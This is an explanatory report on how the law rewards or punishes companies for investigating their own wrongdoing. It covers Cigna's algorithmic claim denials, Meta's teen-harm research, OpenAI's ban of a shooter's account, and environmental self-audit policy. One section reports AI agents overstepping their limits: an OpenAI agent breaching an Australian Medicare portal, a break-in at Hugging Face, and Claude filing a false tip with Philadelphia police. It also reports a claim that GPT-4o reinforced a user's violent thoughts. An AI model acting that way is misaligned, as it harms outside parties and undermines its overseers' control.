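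Cigna also argued that federal law on employee benefits overrode the patients' claim under California law. Drozd disagreed, because the federal statute does not override state laws that regulate insurance. He reasoned that section 1367.01(e) changes what insurers and customers can agree to, because Californians can no longer accept medical decisions by unlicensed people or software in exchange for a lower premium.

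The patients lost other parts of the case. Drozd dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that covered their treatment. Three patients, including Kisting-Leung, could not challenge the use of PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used the system on their claims, and they offered no evidence in reply.

Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, benefited from not knowing that Cigna was using PxDx on his insurance claims. According to the complaint, a 2016 denial letter mentioned PxDx, but he learned that Cigna was using it on his claims only from ProPublica's 2023 article. The three-year deadline for his legal claim that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members ran from "actual knowledge", so Drozd followed the Sulyma case and let that claim continue. Rentsch's claim under California's unfair competition law failed because its deadline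 depended on what a reasonable person would have discovered, and the letter was enough for that.

By August 2026, the only remaining plaintiffs were Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh, whose vitamin D test Cigna had refused to cover. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The two sides proposed an October 29, 2026 deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. An earlier order had set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar suit, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share documents and witnesses. That evidence may show more clearly how the doctors actually worked.

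### What newer rules demand

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, describes the doctor's task in more detail. It covers AI, algorithms and other software tools, so an insurer would gain little by arguing that a system like PxDx is not an algorithm. Under the law, software cannot deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed professional must make that decision by reviewing and considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's individual circumstances and, where applicable, their medical history, which a doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds can't do.

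Federal rules for Medicare Advantage have required something similar since 2024. Plans must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes. An Arizona law passed in 2025 requires medical directors to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment. These rules require much more than a person's name on a denial, but they don't set a minimum time per case or require the doctor to list the records she consulted. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves. The US Department of Labor regulates those employers' plans.

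A patient who sues over a perfunctory review therefore still has to prove that it was perfunctory. ProPublica could report the 1.2 seconds because Cigna tracked its doctors' output. An insurer that stopped keeping such figures would be harder to catch, so a rule that requires examination but no record of it gives insurers a reason to stop keeping them.

Requiring written reasons for denials helps only if the reasons concern the individual patient. Cigna says its PxDx letters already gave specific reasons and cited the relevant coverage policy, but software can insert both without anyone opening the patient's file.

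### Telling a real review from a click

Regulators could use several measures to check whether a doctor had examined a case, though a determined firm could get around most of them.

| Measure | What it can expose | How to get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Reviews too short to be real | Leave the file open on the screen |
| Records opened | Doctors who never saw the file | Open it without reading it |
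| Written reasons | Reasons that ignore the patient | Have software write them |
| Share of proposed denials the doctor rejects | Doctors who never disagree | Reject a few at random |
| Reversals on appeal | Wrong denials that patients contest | Make appealing tedious |
| Planted errors | Doctors who don't notice mistakes | Tip doctors off |

It is easier to identify a fake review from its timing than to confirm a real one. Nobody can read a medical history in 1.2 seconds, but a file that stays open for five minutes may only mean that the doctor stepped away. A minimum review time would also waste effort on simple cases and give doctors a number to aim for.

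The rejection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the software is wrong. If one proposed denial in ten is a mistake and the doctor catches 80 percent of mistakes, she should reject about eight in every hundred. In that case, a doctor who rejects none is almost certainly not reading them. But if the software makes almost no mistakes, a careful doctor will also reject almost none.

A regulator could avoid this problem by slipping a few claims that clearly deserve payment, marked for denial, into a doctor's batches and seeing whether she notices. A doctor who catches 80 percent of such errors would miss three in a row less than 1 percent of the time, while one who signs everything would miss all three. The test would measure whether she catches mistakes, which is why the law requires a doctor's review, though it wouldn't show that she had read any particular patient's file.

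An insurer could learn a lot by running the same test on its own doctors. But the test would also create a record of which doctors failed and how many denials each of them had signed, and patients' lawyers could request that record in discovery.

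## Technology companies sued over what they found at Meta and OpenAI

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, spent years studying how its products affected its users. When some of those users sued, the studies became evidence. OpenAI has a similar problem. It monitors conversations with its chatbot, ChatGPT, for signs of violence, and it banned a Canadian user eight months before she carried out a school shooting. The victims are now suing over what the company did with what it knew about her.

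### What two juries saw

On March 24, 2026, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million under New Mexico's consumer protection law. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child.

The New Mexico jurors decided that Meta had knowingly damaged the mental health of children and had hidden its knowledge of child sexual exploitation, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). In August the judge ordered Meta to change its platforms and pay another $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million. Meta said it would appeal.

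Jurors in Los Angeles found by ten votes to two that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026). Half of the $6 million is punitive damages. California allows these only for malice, oppression or fraud, and plaintiffs in product cases usually prove malice by showing that the company knew of a danger and consciously disregarded it. A company that had never studied its users could still have been negligent, but it might well have avoided the punitive damages.

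Meta and YouTube are appealing the Los Angeles verdict. Meta filed its notice of appeal in July, after the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube followed about a week later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

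Tech Defused reports that jurors in the two trials saw executives' emails, presentations and staff studies. In some of the surveys, a significant share of teenage Instagram users reported unwanted sexual advances. Another study suggested that people felt less depressed and anxious when they used Facebook less. It is hard to tell how much this research influenced the verdicts. The woman's lawyers credited the evidence of what the companies knew. But New Mexico had also run an undercover investigation, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified in Los Angeles.

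### Did Meta start looking less?

In a 2020 study called Project Mercury, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen found that people who deactivated Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. School districts suing Meta allege that it then shut the research down instead of publishing the results, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

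Meta said it stopped the study because the methods were flawed. In internal correspondence, it blamed the results on negative press about social media, TechSpot reports. That concern is reasonable, because participants know they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it makes people miserable may expect to feel better. But researchers usually address this problem by designing a better study. One employee also insisted privately that the evidence was valid, according to HackerNoon.

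In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents about Facebook's effects on teenagers. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told a Senate committee that the company responded with new policies to "manipulate, control, and erase data" and directed researchers to write reports in ways that limited Meta's risk. In written answers to senators, Sattizahn added that lawyers reviewed research on "sensitive" subjects, including harm to children, at every stage. Meta denied that lawyers could approve or reject projects and said they never edited results.

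Another former researcher, Savage (2025), wanted to study 10- to 12-year-olds for a Meta project but said the legal staff never let her do research with anyone under 13. If so, the company chose not to look, though research on young children raises ethical and privacy problems that a careful lawyer would want to settle first. In all, six researchers alleged that lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed safety research, according to *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies*. They said the aim was plausible deniability. The Supreme Court suspected Pentalpha of the same aim in hiding the copied fryer from its lawyer.

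The strongest evidence is four internal documents from late 2022 and 2023, in which Meta researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers. In two, the researchers relayed advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use those passages. Another described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on mental health harms. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia found in October 2025 that the lawyers gave this advice specifically to limit Meta's potential liability (*Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*).

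Williams ordered Meta to hand over the documents under the crime-fraud exception, which removes the protection for confidential legal advice when a client uses it to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found only probable cause and stressed that she was not deciding whether Meta had done anything wrong. Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*.

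Two California courts, one federal and one state, reviewed the same documents in January 2026 and refused to apply the exception. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), which supports Meta's side in the Washington dispute, quotes both rulings, and *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) also reports the federal one. The federal court found no irreversible alteration of evidence, because the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The state court held that advice about "the direction of a client's future research activities" stays confidential as long as the client does not destroy the evidence or conceal it in litigation. In July the District of Columbia Court of Appeals let Williams's order stand, holding that it was not a clear and indisputable error (U.S. Chamber of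 Commerce, *Case Updates*, 2026).

The California state ruling leaves companies plenty of room for strategic ignorance. A company that deletes a finding can lose the confidentiality of its legal advice and be sanctioned for destroying evidence. But if it cancels next year's study on a lawyer's recommendation, its opponents can't see that advice, though they can point out that the study never took place.

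Meta still measured some harms, however. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube’s Design in Harm*, the company found in 2023 that an Instagram feature had recommended adult groomers to nearly 2 million minors in three months. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, told a Tennessee jury that Meta had conducted a large study of harmful experiences among young Instagram users but restricted the findings internally (Dinzeo (2026), *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears*). At another trial in August, he testified that internal studies had shown risks to teenagers but that safety was "not a meaningful priority" (Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026)). Meta seems to have controlled who saw its findings rather than stopped looking for harm.

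### What other companies may conclude

After the March verdicts, CNBC reported that researchers' work can become a liability for the companies that employ them. *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Currier, 2026) reproduces the opening of that article, and *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* (Eberly) summarizes the article's warning that AI companies may become less willing to study how their products affect people. This prediction is plausible, but Eberly does not name any company that canceled a study because of the verdicts.

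There is better evidence of what lawyers tell companies to write down. The Chamber's brief cites a 2023 guide from the Association of Corporate Counsel, *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*, which warns that an employee who writes "this is negligence", even in notes, can create damning evidence against the company. The advice is about wording rather than research, and some of it is sensible, since one engineer's guess can look like the company's conclusion. But an engineer who has to clear every description of a problem with a lawyer has a reason to look for fewer problems.

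The verdicts could also encourage companies to look. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026) quotes a prediction that companies will reassess the safety of their platforms and make sure they understand those platforms. But *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield*, also from Bloomberg Government, warns in-house lawyers that every internal debate over features that keep people engaged is now potential evidence. A company could easily respond to both by ordering a safety review and having its lawyers run it.

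### The account OpenAI banned

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar for what one lawsuit describes as "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account and has said it considered alerting the police but did not, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

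On February 10, 2026, according to the authorities, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the police afterward. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for not alerting them to the account it had banned.

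OpenAI therefore admits that it banned the account and decided not to call the police, but how it reached that decision is in dispute. In March, the parents of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter wounded in the head, sued in British Columbia, claiming that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of a planned attack. Seven suits filed in San Francisco in April allege that a safety team urged management to notify the police, and that OpenAI's leaders chose to deactivate the account instead (NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026)).

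Thirty more complaints followed on September 2. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), they allege that the company's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the safety team and that Altman ratified the decision. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they lack direct proof. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played a part. The parts of his statement that Bond quotes do not address whether the investigators had recommended calling the police.

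### Which claims depend on what OpenAI knew

The victims' claims range from aiding and abetting the shooting to selling a defective product. A company that never monitored its users would be much safer from some of these claims than from others.

| Claim | What OpenAI would need to have known | Could it reach a company that never monitored? |
|---|---|---|
| Aiding and abetting the shooting | That the user was planning an attack | Probably not |
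| Negligence in not telling the police | That she was dangerous, or facts that should have told it so | Only if a court held that it should have monitored |
| Failing to act on the second account | That it had banned her before | Probably not |
| Defective design | Nothing about this user | Yes |

Aiding and abetting generally requires knowing and substantial help. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a suit against social media companies by relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack. The companies had known in general terms that the group used their services, but the relatives had not tied that knowledge to the attack. The June 2025 flag lets the Tumbler Ridge victims argue that OpenAI knew much more than those companies did. OpenAI can reply that it closed the attacker's account rather than helping her.

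The design claim doesn't depend on whether anyone read Van Rootselaar's conversations. According to one complaint, GPT-4o, the AI model she used, was built to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts" instead of challenging them. Under strict liability, the victims would have to show that the design was defective and contributed to the shooting. Eric Goldman, a law professor, rejects the idea that chatbots are defective products. He sees this as a free speech issue and points out that the cause of an atrocity is often unclear.

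If OpenAI had not monitored conversations, it would probably have had a better defense to the first three claims, but Van Rootselaar would have kept her first account. The victims could also have argued that a reasonable company would have monitored its users. The ban helps OpenAI show that it took some care, but weakens any argument that the conversations seemed harmless.

### A duty to tell the police

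OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This is company policy, which OpenAI can revise. Tim Marple, who worked on its investigations team in 2024, wants the law to require reporting. In September he was still criticizing the lack of any meaningful regulation.

A law that required companies to report only the threats they knew of would reward companies that didn't look for them. US law already works this way for images of child sexual abuse. An online service must report the images once it has actual knowledge of them, but the law expressly does not require it to search. Under a similar law on violent threats, OpenAI would have to report those its detection systems found, while a competitor without such systems would have almost nothing to report.

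Adding a duty to monitor would close that gap, but it would considerably reduce privacy, since companies would have to scan everyone's conversations. It would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a system flags 10,000 accounts a year and 10 belong to people who will attack someone. If the company reports them all, the police will receive the names of 9,990 people who were not going to attack anyone. If it reports only the most alarming 100 and misses one attacker, the victims' lawyers will find a flag that the company dismissed, much like a flag dismissed by a radiologist. A company that feared such suits could report far too many people or make its system less sensitive.

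### Publishing an AI agent's misconduct

AI developers have also begun publishing what they learn about their own systems. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehavior by its AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little human direction, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies.

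On November 16 California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot", which a plaintiff's lawyer could quote against it. But keeping quiet would probably not have prevented the suit, because the victim was another company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had also published its own investigation in August.

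Claude submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. This case is a better test because the site had marked the tip as spam, so quite possibly nobody would have noticed it if Anthropic had never looked. The police publicly called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Disclosing the tip therefore caused Anthropic some embarrassment, though the complaint was about the delay. An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare data portal in June drew similar attention to timing, because the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

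These reactions give companies a reason to find problems sooner, but the rules of evidence protect a company more for fixing a problem than for finding it. After its investigation, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal tests. In federal court, a plaintiff generally can't use a later safety measure like this to prove negligence, but many courts admit the investigation that led to it. Environmental regulators often reduce penalties for companies that report themselves, but someone suing for damages has no reason to ask for less because a company did so.

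Some AI statutes require companies to report serious incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) recommends mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymized database modeled on NASA's aviation database. Anonymity would let companies share lessons without giving plaintiffs an admission that could be traced to them. It would work well for a stray police tip but poorly for a break-in that had already been in the news.

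### Are juries punishing knowledge or concealment?

Meta may have lost more for hiding its research than for doing it. The New Mexico jury found concealment, and the Los Angeles jury found a failure to warn. In October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about privacy and content moderation, according to the Associated Press's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports, apparently on the same case, that jurors found 26 willful lies. Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, so the $375 million penalty equals roughly two days of profit, and the $25 billion for deception, by far the largest of these sums, equals five months.

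But a company can conceal only what it knows. It can study a danger and hide the results, study it and act on the results, or not study it at all. The verdicts suggest that hiding the results is very expensive, but they don't show whether acting on them costs less than never doing the study. If a study led Meta to redesign Instagram so that teenagers used it less, the company would lose advertising revenue. A company that skipped the study could still lose a negligence suit, or mislead the public by calling an untested product safe. Neither March jury had to decide that kind of case, because both found that the defendants knew.

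Companies also have commercial reasons to look for problems in their products. Customers are unlikely to give an AI agent access to their accounts if it ignores restrictions, so a developer needs to find that behavior before customers do. The incentive is weaker when a harmful feature also keeps people using the product.

Insurance could help. Trout and colleagues want insurers to test AI agents and base premiums on the results, so that a company would pay less if it looked for problems and fixed them. They write that most of the risk from AI agents now falls under policies written for other purposes, whose premiums don't account for it. An insurer that doesn't charge for the risk has little reason to reward a company for measuring it.

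### Evaluators inside the company

A company has less choice about what it learns if outsiders are also examining its work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

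In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

If an evaluator finds a problem and reports it, the company can no longer claim ignorance. METR may also run a test that a manager would have preferred not to commission. Redacting a finding doesn't restore the company's ignorance, because someone there has to read the finding to remove it. But redaction can keep the finding from the public, and a user who has never heard of the problem is less likely to sue. If someone does sue, redaction alone doesn't stop their lawyers from requesting the full report in discovery.

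A delay is useful if the company uses it to fix the problem, but much less useful if the company keeps selling the product unchanged. The agreed scope of the evaluation may matter more than the delay, because it can keep evaluators away from entire subjects. An evaluator hired to study how agents behave might never see how ChatGPT responds to a violent teenager, or how the company decides when to call the police. Bank examiners face this problem less because they work for a regulator with legal powers and the bank doesn't choose them.

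## Environmental self-audits and rewards for finding one's own violations

A regulator can encourage a company to find its own violations by reducing the penalties for those it finds. American environmental agencies have done this since the 1990s, through a practice called penalty mitigation, for violators that also report and correct the violations.

### The beer that Coors spilled

The Coors Brewing Company paid for an environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, then disclosed the finding that beer spilled during manufacturing was producing illegal ethanol emissions. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) reports that Colorado's health and environment department then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about without the review.

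Environmental law is so technical that a firm often needs an audit to tell whether it complies. Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at four Texas facilities. But an audit also creates documents and gives employees knowledge that they may share with the authorities or have to testify about, which could discourage other companies from auditing.

Many states responded with an audit privilege, a rule that keeps the results of a firm's self-audit from being used in court or disclosed to an opponent. Oregon passed the first in 1993. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) cites a federal list from August 2001 that shows 25 states with a privilege. Twenty of those states also offered some form of immunity, as did Rhode Island, which was not listed as having a privilege.

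The example of the house survey manager shows what privilege and immunity can each do. Once her reports have gone out, not reviewing the files costs her $3,000 and reviewing them costs $8,300. Reviewing costs more mainly because her findings raise from 30 to 90 percent the chance that a buyer traces an error to her. A perfect privilege would hold that chance at 30 percent and lower the cost of reviewing to $3,500. She still wouldn't review the files, because nothing would repay the $500 she spends on the review. If she had immunity for every error she reported, reviewing would cost only $1,100, but the buyers of those houses would get no compensation from her.

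### What the EPA offers

In December 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a more limited approach, its Audit Policy. The EPA divides a fine into an "economic benefit" component, which takes back what the firm gained by breaking the rules, and a "gravity" component, which punishes it. A firm pays no gravity component if it does all of the following, as revised in May 2000:

- It finds the violation through a systematic auditing program.
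- It discloses the violation within 21 days (originally 10), before the government or a private plaintiff prompts it to.
- It corrects the violation within 60 days.
- It takes steps to prevent a recurrence and cooperates with the EPA.

The violation can't be part of a repeated pattern, and it can't be one that has caused or may cause serious harm. A firm that meets every condition except finding the problem through a systematic program gets 75 percent off the gravity component of the penalty. All firms must still pay back any economic benefit they gained from the violation.

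Industry thought the policy offered too little, partly because it is a guideline for prosecutors and settlement talks that firms can't enforce. The EPA thought the states' broader laws went too far. It called them "secrecy and amnesty" policies and threatened to revoke the regulatory authority of states that adopted them.

The 2000 terms were still in force 25 years later. Since 2015, firms have submitted most disclosures through an online portal called eDisclosure. A firm that reports a routine lapse under the federal chemical-inventory law, and certifies that it meets the conditions, automatically receives a notice that it owes no penalty. For most other violations, the firm receives only an acknowledgment, and if the EPA later considers enforcement, it decides then whether the firm qualifies.

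### Two effects of monitoring

The economic theory started with corporate crime. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) showed that holding a firm strictly liable for its employees' crimes can discourage it from monitoring them. Monitoring deters some employees, which lowers the firm's expected fines, but it also makes the authorities more likely to learn of the crimes that still occur.

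Suppose employees commit ten offenses a year and the government catches 20 percent of them, so the firm pays two fines. Monitoring halves the offenses but raises the share caught to 60 percent, so the firm pays three fines. The public is better off with monitoring, but the firm is worse off. Doubling the fine would only double the firm's loss from monitoring.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, distinguish policing measures, which have this problem, from preventive measures, which don't. Preventive measures, such as tighter security at a pharmaceutical warehouse or bonuses that depend on long-run profits, make misconduct harder or less rewarding without changing the chance that the firm is caught. Policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, raise the chance that wrongdoing is discovered and punished.

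Strict liability works well for prevention, because the firm bears the cost of the harm and knows better than a court which precautions are worth buying, but it works badly for policing. This difference is why strict liability rewarded the survey manager for reviewing a batch before release, when she could still prevent harm by repairing the report, and penalized her for reviewing it afterward, when she could only create evidence.

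Arlen and Kraakman favor a high penalty that falls if the firm monitors and reports, with substantial liability remaining even for a firm that did everything asked of it. They reject a general rule excusing any firm that polices itself properly, because the firm would no longer pay for the harm its business causes, so its prices would be too low and it would produce too much. The remaining liability should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. For a $100,000 error that is detected 90 percent of the time, it would be about $111,000, and a firm that hadn't looked would have to face considerably more.

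This mixed rule also helps a company keep its word. A company may announce that it will investigate all misconduct, hoping to deter its employees. But once somebody has misbehaved, an investigation can only hurt the company, so employees may guess that it won't happen. Reducing the penalty if the company investigates gives it a reason to follow through.

### How large the discount has to be

Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, gives a test for whether a firm that already knows of a violation gains by reporting it. If the government has a 20 percent chance of catching the firm without its help, and reporting makes punishment certain, the firm does better to keep quiet unless reporting reduces the penalty to less than 20 percent of the full one.

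The survey manager doesn't yet know of any violation, so the discount also has to pay for her review. Let m be the fraction of the full $100,000 that she pays for an error she finds and reports. Her costs are:

Not looking = 10% × 30% × $100,000 = $3,000

Looking and reporting = $500 + 8% × m × $100,000 + 2% × 30% × $100,000 = $1,100 + $8,000m

The review costs $500, the 8 percent is her chance of finding an error, and the 2 percent is the chance that she misses one. Looking is cheaper if $1,100 + $8,000m is less than $3,000, which means m must be below about 24 percent (0.2375). If the review were free, the threshold would be 30 percent, as in Arlen's test.

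A regulator could instead keep the penalty for reviewers the same and multiply it by k for people who didn't look. Not looking would then cost $3,000 × k, which exceeds the $8,300 cost of looking when k is above about 2.8.

| Rule for errors discovered after release | Not looking | Looking |
|---|---|---|
| Full penalty for everyone | $3,000 | $8,300 |
| Audit privilege that works perfectly | $3,000 | $3,500 |
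| 75% off errors found and reported | $3,000 | $3,100 |
| No penalty for errors found and reported | $3,000 | $1,100 |
| Triple penalty for those who did not look | $9,000 | $8,300 |

Seventy-five percent off sounds generous, but here it narrowly fails.

These remedies also differ in how easily she could cheat. If a court can't tell a token review from a real one, she can escape the triple penalty by spending $5 on a review that finds nothing, for a total of $3,005. The discount for reported errors is harder to get by cheating, because she must have an error to report.

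Arlen applied her test to the 1991 federal sentencing guidelines for organizations. A judge gives a convicted firm a culpability score, which determines how much a base fine is multiplied. A firm with at least 5,000 employees whose senior managers took part in the crime starts at ten points, for a fine of two to four times the base. Reporting promptly, cooperating and accepting responsibility takes off five points, which halves the fine. Reporting therefore lowers the firm's expected fine only if the firm thinks the government is more likely than not to catch it anyway. For a firm that starts at five points, the same reduction cuts the fine by at least 90 percent. So large firms with guilty senior managers, whose crimes can be the hardest to detect, get the smallest discount.

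The guidelines seem to have done little to expose crimes sooner, since Arlen cites evidence that crimes at publicly held firms lasted as long after 1991 as before. In 1999 the Justice Department began encouraging prosecutors not to charge firms that had policed themselves well, a much larger reward.

### Penalizing the failure to investigate

Pfaff and Sanchirico's 2000 article is about a firm that doesn't know what its pipes are leaking, rather than employees who hide things. The firm can't fix a leak until it has paid to find it, and searching makes the regulator more likely to find out about the leak too.

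Suppose a leak does $100,000 of harm and would cost $40,000 to fix, and, following one of the article's examples, the regulator catches 30 percent of unfixed leaks at firms that have investigated and 15 percent at firms that haven't. A firm that knows about the leak has the right incentive to fix it if its expected fine equals the harm, which requires a fine of about $333,000. But a firm that hasn't investigated then faces an expected fine of only $50,000. By finding and fixing the leak, it saves $10,000, while society saves $60,000.

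In general, society gains h − c from finding a harm h that costs c to fix. The firm gains only (q/p)h − c, where p is the chance of detection after an investigation and q is the lower chance without one. Investigating also hurts the firm when the leak isn't worth fixing. If the repair cost $150,000, the firm would rightly leave the leak alone, but investigating would double its expected fine to $100,000. A negligence rule solves this second problem because it doesn't punish a firm for leaving such a leak, but the firm still gains less than society from finding a leak worth fixing.

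Pfaff and Sanchirico's ideal remedy is to fine a firm $333,000 if it investigated itself and $667,000 if it didn't. The expected fine is then $100,000 either way, so investigating no longer raises it. Regulators can seldom see how hard a firm looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three substitutes that regulators can observe.

A regulator could set the fine according to how it discovered the leak. Suppose 70 percent of the investigating firms that it catches are caught with the help of an incriminating internal document, compared with 20 percent of the others. It could then charge $133,000 when there is such a document and $800,000 when there isn't. The expected fine again comes to $100,000 for both kinds of firm. (The article's text puts the lower fine at one-third of the harm, but the sums work only if it is one and a third times the harm.) A memo that a lawyer would normally urge the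 firm not to write would then reduce its fine.

A regulator can also treat disclosure as evidence of effort, since a firm that hasn't investigated has nothing to disclose. The regulator would charge $100,000 for a leak the firm reported and $667,000 for one it didn't. A firm that hid a leak might not be caught, but it would still expect to pay $200,000 on average, so it would do better to report. The weakness is that firms might report their moderate leaks to draw attention away from the terrible ones.

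The remaining proposal, "inverse negligence", adds a surcharge for any harm the firm would have fixed if it had known about it. This reverses the usual approach in criminal law, where knowledge is the aggravating factor. The surcharge suits the survey manager's decision about whether to review a batch before release, because she would always pay $5,000 to avoid a likely $100,000 claim. But the model assumes that an investigation finds everything. A real reviewer misses some errors, and she would face the same surcharge for them as a colleague who never opened the file.

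Unlike the EPA's policy, none of these remedies makes a lower fine depend on fixing the problem, and only one requires disclosure. But they need good estimates of how often the regulator catches each kind of firm. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest getting these estimates partly from industry, which has a strong incentive to show that audits increase the risk of detection.

### Penalties that are too harsh or too small

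If a scheme raises the penalty for not looking, it will eventually apply to a firm that can't pay. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its 2002 conviction for destroying documents about Enron, and 28,000 Americans lost their jobs. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. Hamdani and Klement (2008) argue in *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* that the threat of being put out of business can make a firm monitor less, because the government can carry out that threat only once.

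In their example, a firm has assets of 100 and two employees, each of whom will commit fraud unless monitoring stops them. Moderate monitoring has a 20 percent chance of preventing each fraud, and extensive monitoring has a 50 percent chance. The government catches every fraud that occurs.

| Rule | Expected loss, moderate monitoring | Expected loss, extensive monitoring | Gain from extensive monitoring |
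|---|---|---|---|
| One fraud destroys the firm | 96 | 75 | 21 |
| Fine of 50 per fraud | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Two frauds destroy the firm, one costs nothing | 64 | 25 | 39 |

The harshest rule gives the firm the least reason to improve its monitoring, because even good monitoring often fails to prevent every fraud, and a single fraud triggers the penalty. Hamdani and Klement don't claim this always happens, since severe penalties can work well when a firm can prevent nearly all misconduct.

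A firm that produces AI-assisted work in bulk usually can't prevent every error, even by reviewing everything. If it sends out a thousand reports a day and 1 percent are false, at least one false report is almost certain. Reviewing them all and catching 80 percent of the errors still leaves an 86 percent chance of at least one. If one false report could close the firm, reviewing would do little to protect it. If the firm were instead fined for each error, reviewing would cut its expected fines by 80 percent.

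Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, thinks the fear of excessive punishment is misplaced. He cites the law professor Brandon Garrett, who found that fines on public corporations between 2001 and 2012 averaged 0.04 percent of their market value. The bank Standard Chartered paid $674 million over illegal Iranian transactions that had allegedly earned it $7 billion. When regulators fined Facebook a record $5 billion in 2019, its share price went up.

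Coffee also thinks companies get leniency too easily. By some estimates, a compliance program can help reduce a fine by as much as 95 percent, yet a court considers the program only after it has failed to prevent a crime. Companies have rushed to adopt such programs, but according to figures he cites, only five of more than 3,000 sentenced organizations received credit for reporting themselves. He would reserve leniency for companies that turn themselves in and name the people responsible. His model is the Justice Department's policy for price-fixing cartels, which gives full immunity to the first member to confess and nothing comparable to the rest.

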